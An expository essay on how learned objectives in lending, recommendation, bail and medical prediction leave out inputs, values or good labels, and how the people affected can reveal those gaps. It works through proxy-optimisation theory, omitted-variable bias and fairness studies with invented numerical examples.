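# Harms from variables left out of learned objectives, and how affected people reveal them

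## What can be left out of a learned objective

Machine-learning systems help to decide who gets a loan, which patients get extra care and which answer a chatbot gives. Engineers train such a system either to predict something from records of past cases or to maximise a score for how well it does. People choose what the records contain and what the score measures, and those choices leave things out. Most omissions are harmless, but some do damage because the missing fact would have changed a decision or because the missing thing was what people cared about. A variable can also be present but measure the wrong thing. These faults need different repairs, though they all look the same to a person who has been refused a loan.

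### Labels, rewards and decisions

Most predictors come from supervised learning. Engineers collect past cases and record, for each one, some facts known at the time (the *inputs*) and what happened afterwards (the *label*). A lender's inputs might be income, debts and credit history, and its label might be whether the borrower repaid. A training algorithm then searches for a function that predicts the label well from the inputs. In *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe the ideal function as one that gives, for each combination of inputs, the share of people with that combination for whom the outcome occurred. That share is a risk score, and it describes a group, since everyone with the same inputs gets the same score.

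Using a score to make decisions requires a cut-off, and the right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) gives a lender's expected gain from an applicant as u₊ρ + u₋(1 − ρ), where ρ is the chance of repayment, u₊ is what the lender earns if the borrower repays, and u₋ (a negative number) is what it loses if the borrower doesn't. Suppose a lender makes $500 on a repaid loan and loses $2,000 on a default. The expected gain is zero when ρ is 0.8, so a lender that wants profit approves applicants above 80% and refuses those below. Lenders often use several cut-offs. According to *Credit Scores* (2024), US consumer lenders sort borrowers into five bands, from "deep subprime" to "super prime", and the band strongly influences the credit limit and the interest rate.

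A reinforcement learning system acts, receives a number (the *reward*) rather than a label, and adjusts its rule for acting to collect more reward over time. *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022) treats lending this way. In each round the lender picks some of the applicants, and the reward is the interest earned on good loans minus the capital lost on bad ones. Developers of language models often take the reward from a second model, a *reward model*, trained on human or machine judgements to score outputs.

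Labels and rewards are usually *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for what somebody wants. In an example from *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a lender wants to know about creditworthiness, which no database contains, so it predicts the chance of a missed payment. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, distinguishes several kinds of proxy. A *subset proxy* counts some of the things that matter and ignores the rest, as when someone who values both happiness and beauty pursues only happiness because beauty is hard to measure. A *correlated proxy* counts something that nobody values for itself but that tends to vary with something they do value. Neth also describes a proxy that counts all the right things but gives them the wrong weights, which one might call a *tradeoff proxy*. Using a proxy can still be reasonable, because when the real goal is too complicated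 to measure, there may be no other guide.

### One loan application

Ruth, an invented applicant, wants a $5,000 loan to buy a car. She has little credit history but has paid her rent on time for six years. Two years ago, a $400 hospital bill went to a debt collector while she was disputing it with her insurer. The lender's model estimates a 78% chance that she will repay, and the lender refuses the loan because its cut-off is 80%.

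The rent is an *omitted input*, a fact that would improve the prediction but isn't in the data. Such gaps are common in American credit files. *Market Snapshot* (2023), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for household finance, explains that hospitals, utilities and other non-financial creditors usually don't report payments to the credit bureaus, so paying them on time generally doesn't build credit. An unpaid bill can still reach the file through a debt collector, so bills of this kind tend to show up only when they haven't been paid.

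Suppose half of the applicants with files like Ruth's have a good rent record, and 90% of them repay, while 66% of the other half do. The model's estimate of 78% is right for the group as a whole, but too low for Ruth and too high for applicants who have missed rent. The lender also loses, because it could expect to make $250 on Ruth's loan at a 90% chance of repayment, so it has its own reason to find the rent data.

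Now suppose the lender has the rent record and also knows that Ruth's employer has just cut her hours. Its estimate of her chance of repaying drops to 83%, and suppose this estimate is exactly right. The lender expects to make $75, so it approves the loan. But if the loan is worth $1,000 to Ruth when she repays and costs her $6,000 when she defaults, she can expect to lose $190. Her welfare is an *omitted value*, something people care about that the objective gives no weight to. The lender's formula includes its own loss from a default but not hers. If it counted Ruth's gains and losses as well, the cut-off would rise to about 84% and the lender would turn her down.

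The $6,000 is made up, but borrowers do suffer this kind of loss. *Life after (Soft) Default* (2023) estimates that a default short of bankruptcy or foreclosure takes about 80 points off a borrower's credit score at first, and about $50,000 off her total credit limit in the long run. Ruth's choice to apply is some evidence of what the loan is worth to her, but weaker evidence when the lender knows her odds of default and she doesn't. She also can't rely on the lender's self-interest to keep her out of bad loans. *Improving Investment Suggestions for Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Lending* (2020) found that some loans that ended in default had paid investors a higher return than loans that borrowers repaid, so a system can maximise return without avoiding such defaults.

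The same thing happens outside lending. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (Vika, 2019) calls an objective "flat" in a variable if changing that variable doesn't change the objective's value. A robot with an objective that is flat in the condition of a vase may break the vase while crossing a room, because keeping it intact earns no reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that under certain conditions the damage from an incomplete objective has no limit.

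A *bad proxy* is a different fault. Suppose the lender trained its model on the label "sent to collections" as a stand-in for "failed to repay". Ruth's hospital bill would count as a failure to repay, though she may not have owed it. An unpaid debt also reaches collections only if the creditor decides to pursue it. *Racial Disparities in Debt Collection* (LaVoice and Vamossy, 2019) explains that when negotiation fails, a creditor can write the debt off or pursue it, depending on the likely recovery and the cost. The collector then chooses whether to report the debt to the credit bureaus. Between early 2018 and early 2022, the number of collections entries on US credit reports fell from about 261 million to about 175 million. The CFPB attributes the drop to collectors reporting less, not necessarily to families being better able to pay. Two people who owe the same creditor the same amount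 can therefore have different credit files because their debts went to different collectors.

Suppose 20% of borrowers in each of two neighbourhoods fail to repay. Creditors send 90% of the bad debts to collections in the first neighbourhood and 45% in the second, so a label that records debts in collections is positive for 18% of borrowers in the first and 9% in the second. A model that predicts this label perfectly will rate the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. Adding rent records won't correct this, and better data of any kind may only make the model better at predicting whom creditors pursue. The gap between a label and what it stands for is called *label bias* when it is systematically larger for some groups than for others. This can happen in health care when a model predicts spending in place of need.

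It is harder to tell whether debt records have this defect along racial lines. LaVoice and Vamossy found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were 39% more likely than white borrowers to have a court judgment against them for a debt, holding credit scores, debt levels and other debt characteristics equal. Research for the CFPB's *Who gets sued in civil courts* found more judgments in areas with more Black residents even where delinquency rates were the same. A lender that used judgments as its label would build this difference into its scores. But LaVoice and Vamossy found no link between the gap and measures of racial bias, and their rough calculation showed that differences in family wealth could account for it. If less wealth also means less ability to repay, some of the 39% reflects real credit risk, and how much comes from creditors' choices is unknown.

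We can separate these faults with the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment that *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) takes from earlier work on child-welfare screening. The test is to imagine a model that predicts its label perfectly and consider which problems remain. The missing rent record no longer matters, because a perfect predictor doesn't need it, but the collections label and the harm of default are still problems. We can then suppose that the label is also perfect and records exactly who failed to repay. Any concern that remains, such as the harm of default, is an omitted value.

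This test is much harder to run on a real system than in one's head. Engineers normally check a model against past cases held back from training, and those cases carry the same label. If creditors' habits have distorted the label in the training data, they have distorted it in the held-back cases too, and the accuracy figures won't show the problem.

### Why variables go missing

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019), one of the few close accounts of how a goal becomes a label, also comes from lending. It draws on six months that one author spent in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American company. A subsidiary, which the paper calls CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor or no credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold them to dealers as "leads". CarCorp wanted better leads, which the staff took to mean people a dealer could finance. They planned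 to learn this from dealers' past decisions, but few dealers shared those. The team instead used whether a person's credit score was above 500, a label three steps removed from the original goal.

The model lacked some data partly because of law and cost. The Fair Credit Reporting Act prevented CarCorp from getting exact credit scores without each person's consent, and the company had even rough score ranges for only about a tenth of its leads. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but couldn't tell whether it would help without paying for it first, and didn't buy it. The model did barely better than chance near the crucial score of 500, and the company halted the project. A business analyst blamed the variety of reasons for bad credit, such as gambling, divorce or an income that used to be unstable: "There are literally thousands of reasons that aren't that capture-able."

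Legal bans on collecting a variable can also make it harder to detect faults that the bans didn't cause. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbids creditors to ask about race, religion or sex, which keeps those facts out of the decision but also out of the data needed to check whether a label works worse for one group. LaVoice and Vamossy could compare borrowers by race only after matching credit files to a separate set of mortgage records.

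An objective can also leave out the interests of people the designer doesn't answer to. Everyone on CarCorp's business team agreed that a good lead was one that brought the dealer business. Dealers, not borrowers, paid CarCorp, and the definition didn't include whether a loan would be good for the borrower. Passi and Barocas report that the staff never explicitly debated the ethics of the system. Perhaps the borrower's interests didn't occur to them, or perhaps their jobs gave them no reason to raise the subject. The difference matters because pointing out an omission may not be enough to fix it. A lender that learns about rent records can make money by using them, but one that learns what default does to its borrowers may need a law, a lawsuit or a bad headline before it acts.

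### What affected people know, and how to judge what they find

*Affected people* are those who bear a system's results, whether or not they use it or were consulted about it. For the loan, they include Ruth, her children if a creditor takes part of her wages, and the applicants who were refused. Some of them know things the designer doesn't. Ruth knows about the rent and the disputed hospital bill, and borrowers know most of what the CarCorp analyst thought impossible to capture, because it happened to them.

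Their knowledge also has gaps. Ruth can't see which inputs the model used, or how often creditors pursue people across town. She may not know her rights. Missouri caps wage garnishment at 10% of after-tax pay for a head of household, but the debtor generally has to claim the protection and, according to LaVoice and Vamossy, few do. She also has reason to mention the rent but leave out a gambling debt. Affected people are therefore likely to be good at spotting omitted values, and omitted inputs that count in their favour, but poor at spotting a bad label, which often shows only in statistics about many people.

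Designers can ask affected people in advance what matters, wait for them to complain, or invite them to look for failures by attacking the system (red-teaming). Four tests apply to each method.

*Recall* is the share of real omissions that a method finds. If a lending system has ten harmful omissions and complaints expose three, recall is 30%. In practice, investigators can count only the omissions that somebody has found, so their estimates of recall will tend to be too high.

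*Precision* is the share of reports that point to a real fault. If 200 refused applicants complain and a fault in the system caused 50 of those refusals, precision is 25%. A firm can accept low precision if complaints are cheap to check, but it may stop reading them if checking is expensive.

*Attribution* means naming the variable that was left out, not just noticing that something is wrong. Ruth might write to the lender that she pays her bills and deserved the loan. She would be right, but her letter wouldn't show whether the problem was a missing rent record or a bad collections label. A lender that guessed wrong could spend a year buying rent data without fixing the label.

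The remaining test is whether the finding comes before or after the harm. Ruth learns of a refusal the same day. If she gets the loan and it ruins her, the harm may take two years to become clear, and by then the lender will have approved thousands of others by the same rule. Asking people beforehand avoids the wait, but they have to imagine how a system they have never dealt with will treat them.

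## What optimisation does to a value the objective omits

A lender that gives Ruth's welfare no weight may still sell her a loan that does her good, and a robot that gets no reward for keeping a vase intact may happen to walk around it. Harm becomes likely when the optimiser can gain by using up something the objective leaves out. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave this kind of harm an early name, "negative side effects", in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They pointed out that a designer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but probably can't list everything else in the building that it might break. They also expected side effects to be bad on average, because the world may already reflect what people prefer, so a random change is more likely to make it worse than better.

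### A budget shared by what counts and what doesn't

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* models the argument mathematically. People care about a number of attributes of the world, and their true utility depends on all of them and rises with each one. Raising any attribute uses up some of a fixed budget of shared resources, and each attribute has a minimum value. A designer gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps rearranging the world to raise the proxy.

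Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. If any missing attribute were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free some of the budget without changing the proxy, which doesn't depend on it. The robot could then raise the proxy by spending the freed budget on an attribute the proxy counts, so it would not have settled.

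The final state may still be good overall if people care so little about the missing attributes that the gains outweigh the loss. In the paper's main example, they do care. A website's recommendation system affects four things: ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Ad revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy.

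Suppose the floors are all zero. The best state has 5 of everything, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends up with about 7.07 of each and no diversity or well-being, for a total of about 14.1. The table shows one path to that result from an invented starting point high in diversity and well-being.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
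|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| 3.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Both columns rise together until the proxy reaches 10. After that, true utility falls as the proxy rises. The final step has the worst trade-off, adding about 0.14 to the proxy while taking almost 1.9 off true utility. Because the budget uses squares, cutting diversity from 6 to 5 frees 11 units, while cutting it from 1 to 0 frees only one. A team that watched only the proxy would see steady progress throughout, and its early experience would have given it good reason to trust the proxy.

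A second theorem in the paper gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility, the set of states that the budget allows and that have at least that much utility must be *compact*, which means that it includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must either exceed the budget or make utility very low. If this condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring utility down to any given level, however low, provided that the floor of a missing attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, the guarantee fails too for at least some proxies.

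The recommender can't illustrate unlimited loss, because its budget squares well-being. A negative amount uses up the budget just as a positive amount does, so the system would stop at zero even with a lower floor. An example from Neth does illustrate it. Let *x* be happiness and *y* beauty, let true utility be *x* + *y*, and let the budget require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ be at most 20. Someone who maximises happiness alone, with a floor of zero for beauty, ends up with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at 0. If the floor is −10 instead, *x* rises to about 4.32 and true utility falls to about −5.7. With a floor of −100, true utility falls to about −95.7, while happiness is still only about 0.07 higher than with a floor of zero.

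Omitting something can also be harmless. Neth changes the budget so that *x* + *y* is at most 5, makes true utility *x* + 2*y*, and uses *y* as the proxy. Each extra unit of *y* then replaces one unit of *x* and always adds twice as much utility as that unit did, so maximising *y* alone gives the best possible result. The harm in the other examples comes from diminishing returns, as more and more of the budget goes on things people already have plenty of.

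### When an incomplete objective makes things worse

Neth argues that the compactness theorem explains less than it seems to, because it describes what would happen if floors were low enough, and real floors may not be. In the earlier example of happiness and beauty, with both floors at zero, maximising happiness lowers true utility from 6 to about 4.25 when the start is (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to about 4.25 when the start is (2, 2). The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it can't predict whether optimising an incomplete objective will do harm or help.

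Neth's other objection is that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit. Suppose we pass *x* + *y* through an S-shaped function whose values lie between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same, and someone who maximises happiness alone makes the same mistake as before, but compactness no longer holds. It would be odd if an incomplete objective could fail only when utility has no lower limit.

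Neth offers two conditions in its place. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one missing attribute is above its floor. When it holds, maximising the proxy can't lead to the best state, because doing so drives every missing attribute to its floor. This condition is easy to meet but guarantees little. In the example, the best state has about 3.32 of each attribute, so Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, even though maximising happiness is an improvement from one of them.

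*Actual Balance* requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor now, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Whenever this condition holds, fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. It holds from (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than about 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2).

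The gap in utility between the best state and the one the proxy leads to is also the most that better measurement can be worth. In the example the gap is about 2.4, so a designer should find and maximise the true utility function if doing so would use up less utility than that. A designer who starts from (2, 2) and can't do this is still better off using the crude proxy than doing nothing.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. If optimising the proxy drives a missing attribute to its floor, and any state with the attribute at its floor is worse than today, little remains to prove. I think that's a strength, because people can investigate whether losing the attribute entirely would be worse than what they have now in a particular case. The answer may differ from person to person. Someone with a good credit record and a choice of lenders has more to lose from a new lending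 system than someone every bank already refuses.

Both conditions concern the end of the optimisation process, and Neth notes that they don't show how fast a system gets there. Most systems never do. A lender, for example, can't push its borrowers' welfare to the minimum, because borrowers can refuse a loan, courts limit what creditors can take, and competitors may offer better terms. Real cases probably lie in the middle of the table above, where it is harder to tell whether more optimisation is still helping.

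### Holding things still, or changing the objective in time

The simplest remedy is to forbid the system from changing anything that the proxy leaves out. If diversity and well-being don't change, every gain in revenue or engagement is a real gain, so long as the proxy weighs the two correctly. In the table, the system would stop at the second row, with a utility of 19.5. It would do no harm, but it would miss the best state, which requires giving up a little diversity and well-being.

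It is hard to stop a robot from changing the many things that nobody has written down. Engineers could penalise it for any change to its surroundings, but Amodei and colleagues noted that it would then also resist changes made by nature and other people. They could instead compare the world with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous for a robot carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how engineers describe the world, since a spinning fan may count as a constant feature of a room or as something that changes all the time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which describes a set of small test environments, gives a similar warning about penalties based on a comparison with inaction, even when the comparison covers many variables.

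Another proposal was to limit the robot's empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. This can differ greatly from how much its actions matter. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as a single bit, since the robot can only press it or not. Amodei and colleagues concluded that the real goal is to avoid harming other people's interests, and that there is no need to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. That makes the problem harder, since sensors can detect a change in a room but can't easily detect whether anyone minds.

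The other remedy is to change the proxy as circumstances change. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* defines the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the extra utility from raising it slightly, divided by the budget this uses. In the recommender, each attribute's sensitivity is one divided by twice its current level, so attributes at lower levels are more sensitive. At the start of the table, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 1/6 and the other two 1/12, so the proxy should consist of revenue and engagement. Once all four have reached 5, their sensitivities are equal. If the system keeps optimising revenue and engagement past that point, diversity and well-being become more sensitive, and the proxy should switch to them.

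Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes produces real improvement for a while, and that a designer who keeps replacing the proxy can accumulate these improvements. The proof assumes that the system is efficient, meaning it never sacrifices a missing attribute without gaining something in return. For a system that might destroy things pointlessly, switching it off at once gives the best guarantee. The proof also assumes that the system changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. If the designer can also hold the missing attributes fixed at each step, and builds each proxy from the most and least sensitive attributes, the process converges on the best possible state.

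Neth replies that a designer who could do this would hardly need a proxy. Choosing the next proxy means knowing which missing attribute now matters most, and designers left those attributes out because they couldn't measure them. Calculating sensitivity also requires knowing true utility. Neth prefers a more modest policy, "chill optimization", in which people maximise the best proxy they have, stop if things seem to be getting worse, and look for a better one. They then need only a rough sense of whether life is improving. Even that can be hard to get because the effects may take years to appear and things may be getting worse for unrelated reasons.

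Reports from affected people could help with both policies. For stopping in time, a rise in angry messages from users may be enough, even if the complaints are as general as "This site has become unpleasant". Choosing the next proxy requires reports that help identify which omitted values have declined. For example, "I keep seeing the same argument, and my friends have stopped posting" suggests that diversity and well-being have run low. Even with a precise report, the designer still has to work out how much revenue it is worth giving up to fix the problem, and users may disagree about that.

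### Payoffs that a prediction leaves out

A predictive model affects the world through the people who act on its predictions. If they treat the predicted outcome as the only thing that matters, they can omit a value just as the recommender's designers did. The same omission can mislead researchers who want to know whether an algorithm makes better decisions than people.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues encountered this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which compares judges' bail decisions with those of an algorithm. American judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. The comparison was complicated because the researchers could observe crimes only by defendants whom judges had released, and because judges may care about more than the outcome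 the algorithm predicts. The researchers called the second problem *omitted payoff bias*.

Suppose a judge can release only one of two defendants. The first has a 20% chance of missing the court date. The second has a 25% chance, but he is a single father who would lose his job if jailed, and his children would go into care. The judge releases the father. An algorithm that predicts only missed court dates would release the first defendant, and in a study that counted only missed court dates, this would appear as an improvement of five percentage points. The judge might have known about the higher risk and accepted it for the children's sake.

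When an algorithm seems to outperform a judge, the judge may have predicted badly or may have been pursuing something that the comparison ignores. Kleinberg and colleagues tested the second explanation by looking at other things judges might care about, including violent crime and racial disparities. They found that the algorithm could reduce crime without making those worse. That is good evidence against the omissions they tested for, but researchers can test only payoffs they have thought of and have data about, and the father in the example could name one that the court's records might not show.

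### What a loan does to the borrower

Lending shows more clearly how an omitted value behaves, because the same event, repayment or default, affects both lender and borrower. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) uses the same profit formula as Ruth's lender and adds a second formula for the average change in the borrower's credit score. If ρ is the chance of repayment, that change is c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ), where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋ (a negative number) is the penalty for defaulting. In the paper's simulations, a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, so a loan raises the borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds.

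Ruth's lender has a stricter cut-off of 80%. It ignores credit scores, yet everyone it lends to can expect their score to rise. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if every loan that is profitable on average also raises the borrower's score on average, a lender that seeks only profit can't lower any group's average score. They call such a fall "active harm". They think the assumption is reasonable because a bank loses the amount it lent if the borrower defaults but earns only interest if the borrower repays, so it has to be cautious.

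The lender still turns down applicants with a chance of repayment between 67% and 80%, who would gain from a loan on average. This result is milder than in the recommender, where the system reduces the missing attributes to increase the proxy. Here the lender's and applicants' interests agree over most of the range of repayment chances.

Liu and colleagues found that adding a rule meant to help caused active harm. The rule, *demographic parity*, requires a lender to approve the same share of applicants from each of two groups. In a hypothetical example, 18% of applicants belong to a poorer group. Of every 100 people in that group, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. In the richer group, 80 of every 100 have a 90% chance and the rest are poor risks. Without the rule, the lender approves 20% of the poorer group and 80% of the richer one, and the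 poorer group's average score rises by 10.5 points.

Under the parity rule, the lender must choose a single approval rate for both groups. For every 100 applicants, each percentage point cut from a shared rate of 80% would save the lender $180 on bad loans to the poorer group but lose it $205 in profit from the richer group, which is much larger. So it keeps the rate at 80% and lends to many people who have only a 40% chance of repaying. The poorer group's average score now falls by about 5 points. The rule equalises approval rates, but approval is a poor measure of what a loan does for the borrower.

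Liu and colleagues also ran their model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Demographic parity lowered the expected average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when it cost ten times what a repaid loan earned. Another rule, *equality of opportunity*, requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, and it did not lower the expected average score in either case. But the researchers also proved that in some populations, a lender following this rule approves fewer people in the disadvantaged group than one that seeks only profit.

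These simulations cover a single round of lending and assume the 150-point penalty. With the 80-point drop that *Life after (Soft) Default* estimated, a loan would raise the expected score of anyone with more than about a 52% chance of repaying, and parity rules would do less damage. Liu and colleagues also assume that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged on average. They show that a lender that underestimates a group's scores already lends that group too little, so a rule that pushes it to lend more is more likely to help.

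A bigger problem is that a credit score may be the wrong thing to add. When Ruth's chance of repayment was 83%, her loan would have raised her expected score by about 37 points. She could still expect to lose money on it, because a default is six times as bad for her as repayment is good, while for the lender the ratio is only four. The assumption that protects borrowers' credit scores does not hold for her finances, so even a lender that added credit scores to its objective would approve the loan.

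The alternative that Liu and colleagues propose has the same weakness. Under it, the lender raises the disadvantaged group's average score as far as it can without giving up more than a set amount of profit. This avoids the mistakes of the parity rule, but it works only as well as the lender's model of what loans do to people. If the model covers credit scores but leaves out lost cars and docked wages, the lender's objective is still incomplete.

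Checking the lender's results again later may not reveal the problem. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) extended Liu's model to study how a lending rule performs on the population it has changed. They found that a lender judged on accuracy can improve its results because its borrowers have become less able to repay. They also found that giving more weight to fairness can eventually benefit both sides, for instance when lending to disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point makes them cheaper to serve in future than refusing them would.

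Suppose that refusing an applicant who would repay is as costly to a lender as lending to one who would default, and that an applicant has a 40% chance of repaying. The lender's best decision is to refuse, which will be wrong 40% of the time. If an earlier loan has ruined the applicant and the chance is now 10%, a refusal will be wrong only 10% of the time. The lender's accuracy has gone up because the applicant's life has got worse, and a manager who sees only the accuracy figures would take this for progress.

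Someone has to record what happened to the borrowers before anyone can notice the harm. Earlier methods assumed that designers already knew how a decision would affect people in the long run. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a method that learns this from past cases instead. It can use any effect that someone has measured, such as a borrower's savings rate. Lenders record payments, and credit bureaus keep scores. For most other effects of a loan, such as whether the borrower kept the car or skipped meals to make the payments, the obvious person to ask is the borrower.

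## How a missing input distorts predictions, with cases from lending

Giving full weight to borrowers' welfare would not have stopped the lender from turning Ruth down when it first looked at her file, because without her rent record it underestimated her chance of repaying. Leaving out a fact makes predictions less precise, and it also causes training to attribute part of that fact's effect to whichever inputs vary with it. A standard formula from econometrics gives the size of this shift.

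### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose an outcome *y* depends on two variables, *x* and *z*:

*y* = *a* + *bx* + *cz*

Here *b* is the effect of *x* when *z* stays the same, and *c* is the effect of *z* when *x* stays the same. The data include *x* but not *z*. The two tend to move together, so the average of *z* at each value of *x* is *d*₀ + *dx*, where *d* is how much higher *z* tends to be when *x* is one unit higher. Putting this in place of *z* and collecting terms gives the average outcome for people with a given *x*:

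(*a* + *cd*₀) + (*b* + *cd*)*x*

A model trained on *x* alone therefore gives it a coefficient of *b* + *cd* instead of *b*. Economists call the extra *cd* omitted-variable bias. It is the missing variable's effect times its association with *x*. With several inputs, each coefficient still shifts by *cd*, but *d* then measures the missing variable's association with that input after accounting for the others.

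Suppose loan applicants have a 30% risk of default if they don't pay rent on time and a 10% risk if they do, so *c* is −20. The length of a person's credit file has no effect of its own, so *b* is 0. Of applicants with long files, 90% pay their rent on time, against 40% of those with short files, so *d* is 0.5. A model with file length as its only input will give a long file a coefficient of −10 points, entirely because applicants with long files are more likely to pay rent on time.

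| Applicant | Share of those with the same file length | True risk | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long file, pays rent on time | 90% | 10% | 12% |
| Long file, pays late | 10% | 30% | 12% |
| Short file, pays rent on time | 40% | 10% | 22% |
| Short file, pays late | 60% | 30% | 22% |

Both scores are right on average, since 22% of people with short files do default. But they make the on-time renter with a short file look more than twice as risky as she is, and the late payer with a long file look less than half as risky as he is.

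Suppose 100 people with long files and 100 with short ones apply to Ruth's lender, which gains $500 on each loan that is repaid, loses $2,000 on each default, and refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 20%. Using file length, the lender approves everyone with a long file and no one with a short one, and expects to make $20,000. With rent records, it would approve the 130 people who pay their rent on time and expect to make $32,500. Forty people with short files would gain a loan, and ten with long files would lose one. The other sixty people with short files pay their rent late and would be refused either way.

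The formula also shows when an omission doesn't change the other coefficients. If 65% of both groups paid their rent on time, *d* would be zero, and the model would give file length no weight and score everyone at 17%. It would still be wrong about each person, but the errors wouldn't fall more heavily on people with short files.

When one input stands in for a missing one, its coefficient is reliable only while the relationship between the two inputs holds. Suppose the lender expands to a city where most applicants with short files are recent immigrants, 80% of whom pay their rent on time. Their average risk is 14%, but the model scores them at 22% and the lender refuses them all, so it never collects the repayment records that would show its mistake.

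The borrowed coefficient can also mislead applicants. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025) explains that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to tell people the "principal reasons" for a refusal, so lenders have to work out which inputs counted most against each applicant. A model without rent data can't produce a reason that mentions rent. In the example, the lender's letter would give a short credit history as the reason. An applicant who took this as advice might open two credit cards she didn't need, which wouldn't lower her risk of default.

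### A coefficient with the wrong sign

When the missing variable's effect is large enough, the coefficient on an included variable can have the wrong sign. A well-known case comes from a medical project of the 1990s, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. Researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model produced readable rules, including one that said patients with asthma were *less* likely to die. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, which was not among the model's inputs, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

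Suppose the risk of death is 12% without asthma or intensive care, asthma adds 6 points, and intensive care subtracts 10. If 90% of patients with asthma get intensive care and 10% of the others do, a model that leaves out intensive care will have a coefficient on asthma of 6 − (10 × 0.8), or −2 points. It predicts a risk of 9% for patients with asthma and 11% for the rest. If a hospital sent patients with asthma home because of their lower predicted risk, their actual risk would be 18%.

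Here the prediction causes harm by changing the treatment that made it accurate. Testing the model on held-back cases wouldn't have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. The researchers had a neural network that predicted deaths more accurately, but they decided against using it on patients. It had probably learned the same pattern about asthma, and it might have learned other patterns that nobody could identify by inspecting it.

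Recording the treatment would have solved only part of the problem. A doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen to a patient at home, but the hospitals had sent home few patients with asthma. Even a perfect predictor of deaths under the usual care would rate these patients as low-risk. The label is therefore also at fault by the Oracle Test, because it records whether patients died after the usual care rather than whether they would have died if sent home.

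### Biased predictions from correct labels

An omitted input can make a model treat men and women differently even if the people who labelled its training data did not. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as correct. They converted the essays, letters, résumés and transcripts into embeddings (long lists of numbers that represent a text) and trained a model to predict the scores from these embeddings.

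They then ran an audit. Language models rewrote the applications to make each applicant appear male or female by changing names, pronouns, titles and other cues. The researchers defined the model's bias as the average difference between its predictions for the male and female versions. They proved that for a linear model this equals

*s*₁*α*₁ + *s*₂*α*₂ + …

where each *α* is the coefficient on one feature and each *s* is how much that feature changes, on average, between the female and the male version. The labels can be entirely fair and the sum can still differ from zero, because the coefficients may have absorbed the effect of something missing.

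Isley and colleagues give public service as an example of an input that might be missing. Suppose officers add two points for public service, which 60% of women and 30% of men have done, but the model's features don't capture it. The model can still detect gender, so it will predict 0.6 points more for women. Putting a woman's name and pronouns on a man's application would then raise his predicted score, even though officers never gave points for being a woman.

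The model favoured the female versions by 0.64 ± 0.56 points, an imprecise estimate. Models trained on a broader set of features, including past academic performance that the embeddings captured poorly, showed almost no bias. The officers' own scores also look fair by this measure. After the researchers adjusted for 396 criteria that officers consider important, men scored 0.17 points higher than women (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.41). An omitted input would explain these results well, but Isley and colleagues call it only "one potential explanation" and don't isolate a single missing feature that accounts for the bias.

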